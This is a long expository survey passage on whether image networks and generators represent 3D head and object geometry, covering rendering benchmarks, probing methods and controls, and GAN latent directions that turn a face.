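Consistency can also fail within one picture. Parallel edges in a room should converge on a common vanishing point, and shadows from one lamp should be consistent with a single lamp position. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, tested whether generated scenes obeyed these rules. They gave captions from real photographs to four image generators and trained an ordinary classifier to tell the real pictures from the generated ones. They then kept the pictures on which it was unsure or wrong.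 Three further classifiers each received one type of input instead of pixels: detected line segments, estimated perspective, or the outlines of objects and their shadows.

On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.97 across the test sets. On indoor scenes where the pixel classifier had fallen to 0.51, the classifier given only lines scored 0.82. After training on images from one generator, they also worked on images from DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly, but not on those from DeepFloyd IF. Some of this success may come from generated rooms having a different mix of lines from real ones, rather than from broken geometry. Simple statistics about the lines did beat chance in the study, but the classifiers did better, and maps of what influenced them highlighted mismatched shadows and distorted walls.

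These generators are now old, but the result still matters for interpreting failures, because earlier studies had found information about depth and surface orientation inside such networks. Sarkar and colleagues concluded that the generators couldn't fully turn this information into accurate pictures.

Another old failure appeared when researchers used image generators to make 3D models from text. These methods start with a rough 3D shape, render it from many directions, and adjust it until the generator scores every rendering as a good match for the description. They often produced an animal or person with a face on several sides, which researchers named the Janus problem after the two-faced Roman god.

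According to the survey *Text-to-3D Shape Generation* (2024), adding "back view" or "side view" to the description to match the camera's position helped but didn't solve the problem. *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm* (2023) traces part of the problem to the generator, which drew a peacock from the front when asked for its back. Fronts are more common in the training pictures. *Improving Viewpoint Consistency in 3D Generation via Structure Feature and CLIP Guidance* (2024) reaches a similar diagnosis, and *ConsDreamer* (2025) proposes another remedy for the same bias. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Score Distillation Sampling Based Text-to-3D* (2024) relied on counting by hand because its best automatic detector was right only about half the time.

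A Janus head would get a perfect score on the leftover-error test because it is a solid object whose views all agree. The error arose because the words "back view" had too little effect on which pictures the generator rated as good. This is evidence of a weak link between language and viewpoint, but it doesn't show whether the generator had a decent code for the shape of a head.

### Cube stacks and rooms

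Stacks of cubes have no stock profile, so they are close to the invented object. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (Hayashi and Hirata, 2026) uses 40 puzzles, each showing one stack and three alternatives. The task is to find the alternative that is not a rotation of the original. GPT-5.2, a language model from December 2025 that can also read images, scored 50 per cent, compared with about 79 per cent for people and 33 per cent for guessing.

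Hayashi and Hirata then gave the model a tool that held each stack in 3D, turned it on command and returned a picture. This should have removed the need to imagine the rotation, but over ten runs the score was still between 50 and 62.5 per cent. When the tool could also reset every stack to a common orientation, the score rose to between 85 and 97.5 per cent. So the model could compare two pictures taken from the same side, but it couldn't use the tool to turn one stack to match another.

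A simpler test suggests why. When GPT-5.2 was shown a stack before and after a 15-degree turn, it named the direction correctly in one case out of six. That success may be luck, since it answered "right" four times. It also missed both turns in the plane of the page, where nothing becomes hidden. The models in McCarty and Morales's experiment did well at rotating letters described in words, so some of the difficulty here probably lies in reading pictures.

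Hayashi and Hirata also asked four image generators, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, to turn a stack 30 degrees to the left. All four returned the original picture unchanged, whatever the wording. They clearly failed to draw the view, but we can learn very little from this about what the models represent, because an unchanged picture contains no attempt at a rotation to examine.

Other researchers train view generation directly. Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, worked with unified models, in which one network both reads and produces text and images. They used four drawing tasks:

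- draw what the camera would see after a described movement;
- given two of an object's front, back, left and right views, draw a third;
- draw the missing middle frame of a five-frame sequence;
- draw a scene from a description of where its objects are in 3D.

Training on these drawing tasks raised the model's average score on nine tests of spatial questions from 57.2 to 59.0. Training on the questions also improved the drawing, reducing the error in the camera's viewpoint from 0.41 to 0.38. Both effects fit the idea that answering and drawing share some spatial code, though the gains are small. The second task is the closest to a test of a turning head, but it uses only four standard directions, so a model could pass it with four linked views and no representation of angles between them, such as 35 or 70 degrees.

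*MindView* (2026) is a harder version of this test for whole rooms. Each of its 1,500 items includes six photographs of a room and a sentence describing a new viewpoint, with a real photograph from that viewpoint as the answer. The scoring includes an estimate of where the camera would have to be to take the generated picture. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored highest of eleven generators, with 57.9 out of 100. Its score for camera direction was 49.9, which on the benchmark's scale means an average error of at least 30 degrees.

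All eleven generators did worse with ten photographs than with six, although the extra photographs showed more of the target view. A system that combined the photographs into a single model of the room should do better with more of them. The decline is evidence that the generators don't build such a model, unless they just handle long inputs badly.

### Chairs and faces

*DiTailed* (Taioli, Coelho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image-editing models could show household products, mostly furniture, at stated angles. The angle varied from item to item, averaging 32 degrees for left views and 15 for right views, which makes this a good test of in-between angles. Before special training, five models had mean errors of 22 to 48 degrees on left views and 31 to 42 degrees on right views.

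The errors on right views are worse than they look, because an editor that ignored the angle and always drew the object from the front would have been off by only about 15 degrees. The errors arose partly because the editors sometimes turned the object the opposite way, which Taioli and colleagues distinguish from getting the angle slightly wrong. An editor that confuses left with right can still represent a sofa's shape correctly.

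*SpatialEdit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested rotation to eight named views, such as "front-left". On a scale from 0 to 1, Google's Nano Banana scored 0.42 and the best editor without training on such tasks scored 0.56. A language model assigned these scores, which is a weakness. For camera moves, Xiao and colleagues checked their measures on rendered views whose correct order they knew. The ranking from recovered camera positions correlated at 0.93 with the true order, compared with 0.45 for the ranking from a language-model judge.

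Ordinary measures of picture quality can mislead in the same way. In *Can Learning to Answer Spatial Questions Improve Novel-View Generation?* (2026), one change to a model made its new views match the real photographs more closely, pixel by pixel, but raised the camera path error from 0.185 to 0.267.

The largest test on faces, *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026), evaluated about a million edited images. Most models did worst at turning the head or gaze. On one set of celebrity photographs, Nano Banana scored 62.6 out of 100 for these edits and 87.9 for hair. The requests were only to look left, right or straight ahead, so the study did not test exact angles. *FaithfulFaces* (2026) also found that in generated video, a face tends to look less like the same person as it nears profile.

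Majid, Kim and Sapiro (2026) come closer to testing the geometry in *An Evaluation Framework for Generating Multi-View Images of a Person*. They started from 40 generated pictures of someone in a room, facing the camera, and asked four current image editors for views from each side. If the camera moves around the person, the head and the room should appear to turn by the same angle. The editors tended to turn the head and leave the room unchanged. They also tended to treat "right" as the direction the face should point, although the request was for the camera to move to that side.

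Majid and colleagues measured this with two networks. One estimates how far the head has turned, and the other uses only the background to estimate how far the camera has moved. The difference between the two estimates should be near zero. They tested 400 images from a version of the Qwen editor with an add-on for moving the camera. In only 169 images, the head turned at least 30 degrees in the right direction and the estimates differed by at most 20 degrees. The estimates also matched well in another seven, but either nothing had turned or everything had turned the wrong way.

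GPT Image 2 changed the background about four times as much when asked to move the camera as when asked for a "side profile view". Turning the head is a reasonable way to produce a side profile, so some backgrounds may have stayed the same because the request was ambiguous, not because the model lacked 3D geometry. Majid and colleagues suggest that backgrounds also stay the same because these editors are designed to tie each patch of the new picture to the same position in the old one. This tendency to copy would keep the room unchanged no matter how well the network represented it.

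### Reading a pass or a failure

A model may succeed on chairs and faces by recalling them from training. Even consistent views of an unfamiliar object could come from trigonometry worked out in text or from blending views.

Failures are also hard to interpret. In Taioli and colleagues' study, 10,000 training steps on furniture reduced one editor's mean errors from between 18 and 39 degrees to under 2.5. In *MindView*, the same number of steps raised the score of BAGEL, an open model, from 40.0 to 64.4 on rooms that were not in its training set, which put it above GPT-Image-2. The original failures therefore didn't come from a fixed limit of the networks. The training may have connected an existing spatial code to the right words, or it may have taught the models something new. For furniture, this could be a better set of stored views, because the training and test angles came from the same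 narrow ranges. We can't tell which happened by comparing the pictures from before and after training.

None of these studies had a language model draw the same head in code from several angles. If a model failed such a test, the most obvious alternative explanation would be clumsy drawing, which repetition helps to measure. If the model draws the front view ten times and the nose moves by about 0.05 between attempts, a nose that is 0.25 out of place at 45 degrees is unlikely to be a slip. A tester can also ask for a few labelled dots instead of a finished face. If the dots fit one head and the finished faces don't, the fault is probably in the drawing.

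## Reading viewpoint and shape from a network's activations

A network may represent a head well and still draw it badly. Researchers can test for the representation without a drawing by looking for the head's angle in the network's activations. They usually train a probe, a small model that predicts a property, such as the angle, from the activations of a larger network whose weights stay fixed. Most probing for viewpoint involves networks that take images as input, because researchers can measure the angle in each photograph.

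### From photographs to an angle

Shkolnikov (2026) tested fourteen networks with linear probes. For head angles, the data were 15,678 pictures of 20 people, each with a measured head position. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every picture through the network and record the activations at one layer. Most of these networks divide a picture into small patches and compute a list of about a thousand numbers for each patch.
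2. Average the lists over the patches, which leaves a single list, h, for the whole picture.
3. Using the pictures of 16 people, find the weights W and constants b for which Wh + b comes closest to the measured angles. A penalty on large weights discourages fits that depend on accidents of these particular pictures.
4. Apply the same W and b to the other four people and compare the predictions with their measured angles.

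A weighted sum of pixels can't find a nose in a photograph, so if a weighted sum of the activations recovers the angle, the network must have already done the complicated processing.

It is better for the probe to predict the sine and cosine of the angle and convert the pair back into degrees, because a single number would have to jump from 360 back to 0. Heads in photographs seldom turn through a full circle, but sine and cosine still suit them because they determine where the features appear on the page. When the toy head turns to the right by an angle t, the gap between its eyes is 0.7 cos t and the tip of its nose is 0.35 sin t to the right of the point midway between them, so neither distance is proportional to t.

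Some networks do arrange viewpoints this way. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) rotated a figure made of blocks through 360 degrees and plotted the activations of two large networks in two dimensions. The points formed a smooth loop in order of angle at layer 16, much like the circle Ding found for camera direction, but not at layer 3.

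Testing a probe on new people shows whether the code for angle means the same thing for different heads, as it should if viewpoint is coded separately. Testing on new angles shows whether the activations change in an orderly way between the fitted views. For example, a tester could fit the probe at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees and test it at 45. If the network had stored only a few unconnected views, the probe would have no basis for estimating the new angle. But a network could also pass with stored views that each respond to a wide range of angles, because a head at 45 degrees would partly activate the views on both sides. Fitting the probe near the front and testing it near the profile is a harder test. Even then, as Ding noted, the held-out angles are new to the probe but not to the network.

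### What a probe would score anyway

Suppose a network has located the eyes and nose on the page and worked out nothing else. On the toy head, a linear probe can divide the gap between the eyes by 0.7 to get the cosine, and the offset of the nose by 0.35 to get the sine. Together these give the exact angle, even though the network doesn't encode depth. On a head whose nose reaches 1.4, the same probe will give 42 degrees for a turn of 30. Testing the probe on new people therefore exposes this shortcut only to the extent that their faces differ in depth from the ones used to fit it.

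A sensible baseline is to fit the same probe to the raw input, either the pixels or the page positions of a few landmarks. If the probe does no better on the network's activations than on the landmark positions, it shows only that the activations encode where features such as the nose are on the page.

Another baseline is the same network with random weights. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) notes that probes can recover a good deal even from random features. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) report that a linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, identified words' parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy. The probe still reached 96.3 per cent when an untrained network processed the same word codes in place of ELMo's trained layers.

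Hewitt and Liang's main contribution was a control that uses random labels. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label, so its score on them measures how much it can memorise. They defined selectivity as the probe's score on the real parts of speech minus its score on the random ones.

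| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is barely more accurate than the linear one on the real labels, but it can memorise nearly everything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, still presents selectivity as the standard check. It interprets low selectivity to mean that the probe's accuracy can't show whether the information is present, not that the information is missing.

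For a continuous quantity such as an angle, the probe's error on the real labels is compared with its error on shuffled labels. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes language models for geographical knowledge, shuffles the labels ten times and averages the resulting errors. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the real-label error to that average. A head-angle probe that was off by 6 degrees on the real labels and 24 on shuffled ones would score 0.75.

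However, shuffling the labels is less informative for heads than for words. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the words that the probe memorised appeared again in the test. If everyone in a head-angle test is new, memorising doesn't help, and a probe of any size will fail on shuffled labels. The control then can't show whether the probe is powerful enough to work out the angle by itself. Belinkov makes the related point that it is unclear how to extend these control tasks from single words to whole sentences.

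The size of the probe is a separate problem. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activations preserve all of the input, a large enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Even if the activations were just a copy of the photograph, such a probe could learn to estimate head pose.

Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. Some use only linear probes, while others argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. Linear probes measure something different, which is how easily the information can be extracted. A photograph of a head already contains plenty of information about the head's angle, so the amount of information in a network's activations can't show that the network has built a representation of that angle. It matters more how much computation the probe needs to recover the angle. Belinkov describes proposals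 to report accuracy for probes of several sizes, which would show both how much information is present and how easily it can be extracted.

### Heads, objects and gaze in fourteen networks

Shkolnikov reports most results as R², the share of the variation in an angle that the probe accounts for. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average angle scores 0. The table shows results for three of the networks on the four test people. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and SigLIP 2 learned partly by matching images to captions.

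| Movement of the head | DINOv3 | DINOv2 | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 0.705 | 0.668 | 0.385 |
| Nod | 0.948 | 0.874 | 0.902 |
| Tilt | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.078 |
| Mean of the three | 0.607 | 0.532 | 0.455 |
| Mean with a probe that selects patches | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.787 |

The turn about the vertical axis is reasonably easy to read from the DINO networks and much harder from SigLIP 2. The plain probe can barely read a sideways tilt of the head. In the last row, the probe learns which patches to give more weight instead of averaging them all. With DINOv2, this raises the score for turns from 0.668 to 0.958 and for tilts from 0.052 to 0.779.

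Shkolnikov's explanation is that the face fills only part of these pictures, so averaging mixes it with the background. In a test of this, removing the 100 patches with the largest activations from DINOv3's output lowered the mean score by 0.126. Removing 100 random patches lowered it by 0.107, so the test only weakly supports the explanation. The patch-selecting probe also had an advantage, because its training stopped at the point where it did best on the test people.

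The scores also come from tests on only four people. 6DRepNet, a network designed to estimate head pose, has a published average error of 2.66 degrees on this collection, but its error was 6.10 degrees on these four people with a different face detector. The best accuracy to expect on this task therefore depends heavily on the details of the test.

The differences between networks disappeared when Shkolnikov tested rigid objects. On 900 frames from videos of 21 objects, the probes accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in rotation for every network. On 45,000 photographs of faces, DINOv3 gave the best estimates of gaze direction, with a score of 0.787 and an average error of 3.14 degrees.

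The main experiments used photographs of hands, and the probes predicted how far each finger was bent. Five networks had nearly the same score, about 0.55, even though their activations were organised quite differently. The similarity between two of them was only 0.41, on a measure where 1 means essentially the same arrangement. Shkolnikov notes that this may not be surprising, since the probe needs just five numbers from a list of about a thousand, and many different lists could supply them. Likewise, two networks with equally readable head angles may have little else in common.

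These comparisons show which kinds of training make an angle easier to read. They don't rule out the landmark shortcut, because a network better at locating noses and eyes would also score higher.

### Information that a network doesn't use

Even if a probe passes every control, its success shows only that the activations vary with the head's angle, not that anything later in the network depends on this. Researchers train the probe after the network and for a different task, and Belinkov calls the gap between the probe and the network a main limitation of probing.

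In an experiment that Belinkov describes, Abhilasha Ravichander, Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained language networks on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property couldn't help with the task. Probes could sometimes predict it from the activations anyway. Similarly, a network that only had to detect glasses might encode the angle of the head because turning the head changes the picture.

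The hand photographs give a clearer example of information that doesn't reach the output. One of Shkolnikov's networks was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a language model that can also read images. A linear probe on its activations predicted the finger angles with an average error of 7.28 degrees. When asked to state the angles in words, the model was off by 39.3 degrees, or 20.0 degrees when given three worked examples.

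The angles of most fingers have a standard deviation of 13 to 16 degrees, and the thumb's is about 5. If the angles follow a bell curve, always guessing each finger's average angle would be off by roughly 10 degrees on average. So the written answers were less accurate than this fixed guess, and the probe was moderately more accurate.

Brief extra training on 2,000 hand pictures reduced the error in the model's written answers to 7.45 degrees. Another model, Gemma 3, reached 6.51 degrees after the same training, about as good as the probe on its original activations. Shkolnikov concludes that the angles were already in the network and that the training connected them to the text. That is plausible, but some of the original error may have had a simpler cause. The target was an average over three joints of each finger, and the three examples given to the model may have been too few to show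 the range of numbers expected.

In image generators too, a code that researchers can read may not control the output. Ding could read the camera's direction from PixArt-α, but changing that code didn't turn the view. To find out whether a network uses a code, researchers have to alter it and look at the result. They have done this with the depth information that probes can read in Stable Diffusion, another image generator.

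### Depth that doesn't hold an object together

A probe for angle tests only whether a network encodes viewpoint. El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) also tested for shape in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*. They checked whether a network's activations encode the depth and slant of visible surfaces, and whether the activations for a point on an object stay recognisable when the camera moves.

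For depth, they trained a fairly large non-linear probe on combined activations from several layers, because they saw no reason to expect a network to store depth linearly or in a single layer. In photographs of rooms, the probe's estimate was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for 93 per cent of pixels with DINOv2, 83 per cent with Stable Diffusion and 52 per cent with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

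A probe this large must compute some of the depth itself. It may do worse with CLIP because DINOv2 has already computed part of the depth, or because CLIP discards more of the picture. The comparison shows that DINOv2's activations are a much better starting point for computing depth, but not how much of the computation DINOv2 has already done.

For the second test, they took two photographs of the same object from different directions and, without training a probe, matched each point in one to the point in the other with the most similar activations. The table gives the percentage of matches that were close enough to the correct point on the object, for a late layer of DINOv2 and the Stable Diffusion layer that did best on small turns.

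| Angle between the two views | DINOv2 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30° | 90.6 | 91.2 |
| 30° to 60° | 69.3 | 58.9 |
| 60° to 90° | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| 90° to 120° | 32.0 | 11.1 |

Some decline is inevitable for both networks because two views 100 degrees apart have less surface in common, but this doesn't explain why Stable Diffusion falls from slightly ahead to far behind. On pictures of chairs from different directions, it confused one leg with another and one corner of the seat with another, but seldom a leg with a corner. The matches seemed to depend on the type of part and its position in the picture, so a leg on the right of one picture matched a leg on the right of the other. El Banani and colleagues suspect a link with the Janus problem, because a network whose representation doesn't distinguish one ear from another could give two faces the same ear.

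They describe the representations as consistent within a view but not in three dimensions. In Marr's terms, the networks seem to have something like a 2½-D sketch but not the object-centred model that comes next in his theory. Good depth information might even make matching harder, because a surface's distance and slant relative to the camera change when the object turns.

These networks are now a few years old, and *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) reports a newer method whose matching error stays low even at extreme angles. It also introduces a stricter probe, which must give the direction of every surface in one 3D frame shared by all the views, instead of a separate frame for each camera. The paper argues that because the main network is frozen, the probe only reads out geometry that is already there. But the probe itself combines information from several views, so it could also be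 aligning them.

### Rotated blocks and paper polyhedra

In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of pictures of unfamiliar figures made of cubes. The second picture in each pair showed either the same figure rotated or a rotated mirror image. People took longer to tell which it was when the angle between the figures was larger, and Shepard and Metzler took this as evidence that people were turning the figure in their minds.

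This is a useful test for networks because a network can't tell a figure from its mirror image using a list of parts. Both have the same number of cubes in arms of the same lengths, and they differ only in how the arms are arranged in space.

Mason and colleagues generated 20,000 such pairs, with figures of five to nine cubes, and gave them to four families of networks, each in three sizes. Their probe passes the activations for both pictures through the same small network and uses the differences between the results to predict whether the second figure is a mirror image. They trained and tested it separately on every layer.

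When both views were from the same height, so that the figure only turned about the vertical axis, every network did better than chance at some layer. When the camera could also move up or down, only the largest version of DINOv3 succeeded, and only around layers 18 and 19. The information was usually strongest in the middle layers and faded towards the end, probably because many networks learn to produce the same final output for an object whatever its position.

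The probe is non-linear and was trained on thousands of pairs, so it probably solved part of the task itself. But it failed on free rotation with nearly all the other networks, so DINOv3's middle layers must have contributed something those networks lacked. Unlike a head-angle probe, it couldn't have succeeded by reading the viewpoint alone.

In *GIQ*, Michalkiewicz, Sokhal and colleagues (2025) used polyhedra, solids with flat faces, because their geometry is known exactly. The 224 solids range from the cube to star-shaped solids with more than a hundred faces, and the collection includes both computer renderings and photographs of paper models. In one test, the researchers trained a linear probe on renderings to detect symmetries of the solid object, such as looking the same after a quarter turn, then tested it on solids left out of its training.

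With DINOv2, the probe detected quarter-turn symmetry in the photographs with up to 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is strong evidence of generalisation, since the shapes, lighting and backgrounds were all new to the probe. But detecting this symmetry doesn't require a complete model of the solid, because a square face or a corner where four edges meet is often a clue to it, and either may be visible from one side.

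A harder test was to judge whether a rendering and a photograph showed the same solid. When the alternatives were similar in shape, most networks did little better than chance, even with a non-linear probe. SigLIP reached 69 per cent and DINOv2 67. Forty-two people, with 30 seconds for each question, averaged 68 per cent.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues also asked four chat models from early 2025 to name the solids. OpenAI's o3 named all five Platonic solids, but every model scored below 20 per cent on the less familiar Catalan and Johnson solids. Some answers contradicted what was plainly visible. For example, o4-mini-high correctly reported pentagonal faces but also reported hexagons that weren't there.

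Michalkiewicz and colleagues interpret these results as a gap between the geometry that networks encode and their ability to reason about it. The results fit that view, but the comparison is less direct than Shkolnikov's comparison for hands. The symmetry scores and the names came from different networks, so the chat models may lack the information that the probe found in DINOv2. The naming task also tests vocabulary, since there are 92 Johnson solids.

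### A probe with a renderer inside it

In *Revisiting Marr in Face*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2024) built a much more elaborate probe to look for Marr's stages in networks that process faces. Their graphics probe converts activations into a depth map, a map of surface colours, a viewing direction and a description of the lighting. A renderer combines these into a picture, which should match the original photograph. The depth map can be flat if that is enough to reproduce the photograph.

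They attached these probes near the beginning, middle and end of a 12-layer network. The training data combined about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with pictures of 41 scanned heads, each rendered at 13 angles from one profile to the other.

The depth maps from the network's early layers were flat. Those from the middle layers were shallow reliefs, like the head on a coin, with slanted surfaces that produced shading but little depth. Those from near the end had the full depth of a face. The study's measure of depth variation rose from 0.2 to 2.0 to 16.3 across these three stages, and Zhu and colleagues set the threshold for a full three-dimensional shape at 15. Four other network designs showed the same progression, though the lowest final value among them was 15.4, just above the threshold.

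The direction of view also changed. It stayed at zero in the early and middle layers, so the probe represented a turned head as a picture of a turned head. In layers near the end, the probe represented a face pointing forwards and a separate angle, mostly between −50 and 50 degrees. Some of the middle probes responded mainly to faces turned left and others to faces turned right, whereas the last probes responded to parts such as the forehead or jaw at any angle.

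This looks like all three parts of a three-dimensional representation, but the researchers wrote the combining step themselves, as the renderer. They also trained the whole network through that renderer instead of freezing an existing network and probing it, so the network learned to produce the inputs the renderer required.

The training also rewarded the network when the renderer could reproduce the photograph from a left-right mirrored copy of the shape and colours. This works best if the stored face is symmetrical and points straight ahead, and the direction of view accounts for any turn of the head. So the object-centred arrangement in the last layers is at least partly a result of this reward.

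When Zhu and colleagues trained the network with the same renderer but only on frontal faces, the depth stayed shallow even in the last layers. The renderer alone is therefore not enough to produce full depth, and the network also needs to be trained on faces seen from different angles. This makes sense because, if the heads never turn, learning how far the nose projects does little to improve the network's performance.

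The study therefore shows that a network can learn the depth of a face from ordinary pictures if it is trained to reconstruct them with a 3D renderer. It doesn't show that a network trained to recognise or draw people would do the same. Testing that would require freezing such a network, training the graphics probe on its activations and comparing the results with those from an untrained network. Even the deepest shape in the study is a relief of the front of the face, without the back of the head.

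### Faces that look alike to a brain or a network

Researchers can also study viewpoint without training a probe by using similarity analysis. They record the network's activations for pictures of several people at several head angles, calculate how similar the activations are for every pair of pictures, then look at which pairs score as similar.

| Pair of pictures | Code tuned to single views | Mirror-symmetric code | Code that ignores viewpoint |
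|---|---|---|---|
| Different people, same view | Similar | Similar | Different |
| Same person, left and right profiles | Different | Similar | Similar |
| Same person, front and profile | Different | Different | Similar |

All three patterns occur in the brains of macaque monkeys. Winrich Freiwald and Doris Tsao (2010) recorded from neurons in several areas that respond to faces while the monkeys looked at pictures of 25 people in eight head positions. In the middle areas, the responses depended mainly on the view. In AL, an area further forward, many neurons responded the same way to the left and right profiles. In AM, further forward still, the responses depended mostly on who the person was and much less on the view.

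A network can reach the mirror-symmetric stage without representing depth, even though this stage looks like a step towards representing a solid head. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* explains this using networks that learn to tell apart categories of symmetric objects. These networks map where features occur in a picture, and after training, mirroring the picture also mirrors the maps. A later layer pools each map over all positions, which discards the difference between left and right, so left and right profiles get the same code. The network still distinguishes a half-profile from a front view.

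All of this happens in two dimensions. Mirror-symmetric tuning also suggests a check for head-angle probes. The cosine of an angle is the same for equal turns to the left and right, while the sine changes sign. In a layer with purely mirror-symmetric tuning, a probe could therefore recover the cosine but not the sine. This would show how far the head had turned but not which way, so there would be no way to tell which cheek a mark belongs on in a drawing based on that layer alone.

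To recognise someone from any side, a system needs a code that ignores viewpoint, as AM's nearly does. But that code can't produce a chosen view by itself, because it is the same for the front and the profile. To draw one or the other, the system needs a separate viewpoint code and a way to combine it with the shape.

A code that stays the same at every angle doesn't necessarily describe a shape. A network could assign each of a thousand familiar people a number that stays the same at every angle but carries no information about the shape of their face. A better test is to fit a probe for a measurement, such as how far the nose projects, on pictures near profile and then test it on new people at 45 degrees. If the network encodes shape, the probe should give the same length for a person at both angles, even if the network has never encountered that person.

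## Turning a head inside a face generator

A network that generates faces allows a more direct test than one that only takes them as input, because researchers can change its input numbers and look at the resulting face. Most of this work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produced the most realistic artificial faces from around 2018 to 2021. Diffusion models have since replaced them for most image generation, so these results provide little direct evidence about current products. The results are still useful because a GAN makes a whole face from one short list of numbers in a single pass.

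### From a latent code to a face

A GAN consists of two networks that train together. The generator turns a latent code, typically 512 random numbers, into a picture. The discriminator receives both real photographs and generated pictures and estimates which are real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell them apart and the generator to make its pictures harder to distinguish from photographs. After training, the generator can produce a new face from each new code without the discriminator.

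StyleGAN, the best-known face generator of this kind, first converts the random code into an intermediate code, w, and then feeds w into every layer. The early layers determine the broad layout of the picture, and the late ones add texture. Nothing in the training requires the generator to treat heads as solid or to show the same person twice.

### A direction that turns the head

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, found that they could turn a generated head by adding a multiple of one fixed direction n to its code z:

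z' = z + αn

To find n, they generated 500,000 faces. A separate network located the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth in each one, and they used these points to estimate which way the head faced. They took the 10,000 heads turned furthest left and the 10,000 turned furthest right, and used most of them to fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups by their codes alone. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in the space of codes, and n is perpendicular to it.

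Of the 480,000 faces outside those two groups, 90 per cent fell on the correct side of the boundary. The equivalent boundaries for smile, age, gender and glasses were 75 to 84 per cent accurate. Although the classifier's labels were only "left" and "right", increasing α turned the head gradually and could produce profiles, which were scarce in the training photographs.

Other methods find such directions without labels. *GANSpace* (2020) samples many codes and uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which they vary most. Only the first 20 of these directions make large changes to layout and viewpoint, and the second changes head rotation and gender together. *2D GANs Meet Unsupervised Single-view 3D Reconstruction* (Liu and Liu, 2022) summarises another method, SeFa, which doesn't need samples. It takes the weights that carry the code into the early layers and computes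 which directions they amplify most. With either method, someone has to look at the pictures to see which direction turns the head.

### Rotation, or a path through similar photographs

As the code changes, the generator might produce a series of different but similar faces, each turned a little further than the last, which would look on the screen like one head turning smoothly.

In that case, other features, such as smiling, should change with the angle as they do in the training photographs. In *Efficient Geometry-aware 3D Generative Adversarial Networks*, Chan, Lin and colleagues (2021) plotted smiling against head angle in FFHQ, a large set of face photographs used to train many of these generators. People facing the camera smiled more often than people facing away, probably because people posing for a portrait tend to face the camera and smile. Gaze also varies with head angle, as *Next3D*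 (2022) notes.

Shen and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.01 between pose and smile in faces from a generator trained on a different set of photographs. This rules out a link between smiling and turning left, but it doesn't test the link between smiling and facing forwards, because their pose score runs from left to right. If people smile most when facing forwards and equally little on both sides, the two halves cancel and the correlation is zero however strong the link is.

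There is better evidence on whether the person stays the same. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, used a face-recognition network to compare faces before and after each edit. In StyleGAN, moving w along the pose direction changed the identity by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, the most of any direction tested, compared with 0.21 for the smile direction. Some of the difference must come from the recognition network, because turned heads are hard for such networks even in real photographs.

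Once a code is more than about 5 units from the boundary, the face no longer resembles the original person. Random codes almost never lie that far out, so this may only mean that the edit has left the region in which the generator trained, but a true rotation would never change the person.

Shen and colleagues also applied the pose direction to subsets of StyleGAN's 18 layers. Applying it to only the first two layers raised the pose score by 0.42, compared with 0.51 for all 18, and applying it to only the last ten had no effect. A separate viewpoint code would produce this pattern, but shape seems to occupy the same layers. Liu and Liu examined an earlier method that copies the codes for the first four layers from one generated object to another. The second object took on the first one's viewpoint and some of its shape.

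### Recovering a shape from the generator's pictures

If a generator's turned faces all fit one solid head, it should be possible to work out that head from them. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Do 2D GANs Know 3D Shape?*, built a method called GAN2Shape to do this with StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN that had trained only on flat pictures. For each face, the method goes through these steps:

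1. Give the face a depth map in the shape of an ellipsoid, and adjust its surface colours until a renderer reproduces the original picture.
2. Turn the ellipsoid to many random viewpoints, light it from random directions and render it. The results are crude, with the features smeared over an egg.
3. Train another network to find, for each crude picture, the change in w that brings StyleGAN2's output closest to it. These outputs look like natural faces turned in roughly the intended direction.
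4. Fit one depth map and one set of surface colours to all these outputs, while estimating a separate viewpoint and lighting for each.
5. Put the new depth map in place of the ellipsoid and repeat, normally for four rounds in all.

The toy head shows how the third and fourth steps can improve on the egg. Suppose the starting shape is a ball of radius 1, so the tip of the nose has a depth of 1 instead of the correct 1.2. After a turn of 20 degrees, the nose on the ball is at 1 × sin 20° = 0.34. Suppose the nearest face StyleGAN2 can make has its nose at 0.41, because noses are usually there on faces turned that far. Once the other features have fixed the angle, the fit uses the generator's nose position to correct the depth to 0.41 / sin 20° = 1.2.

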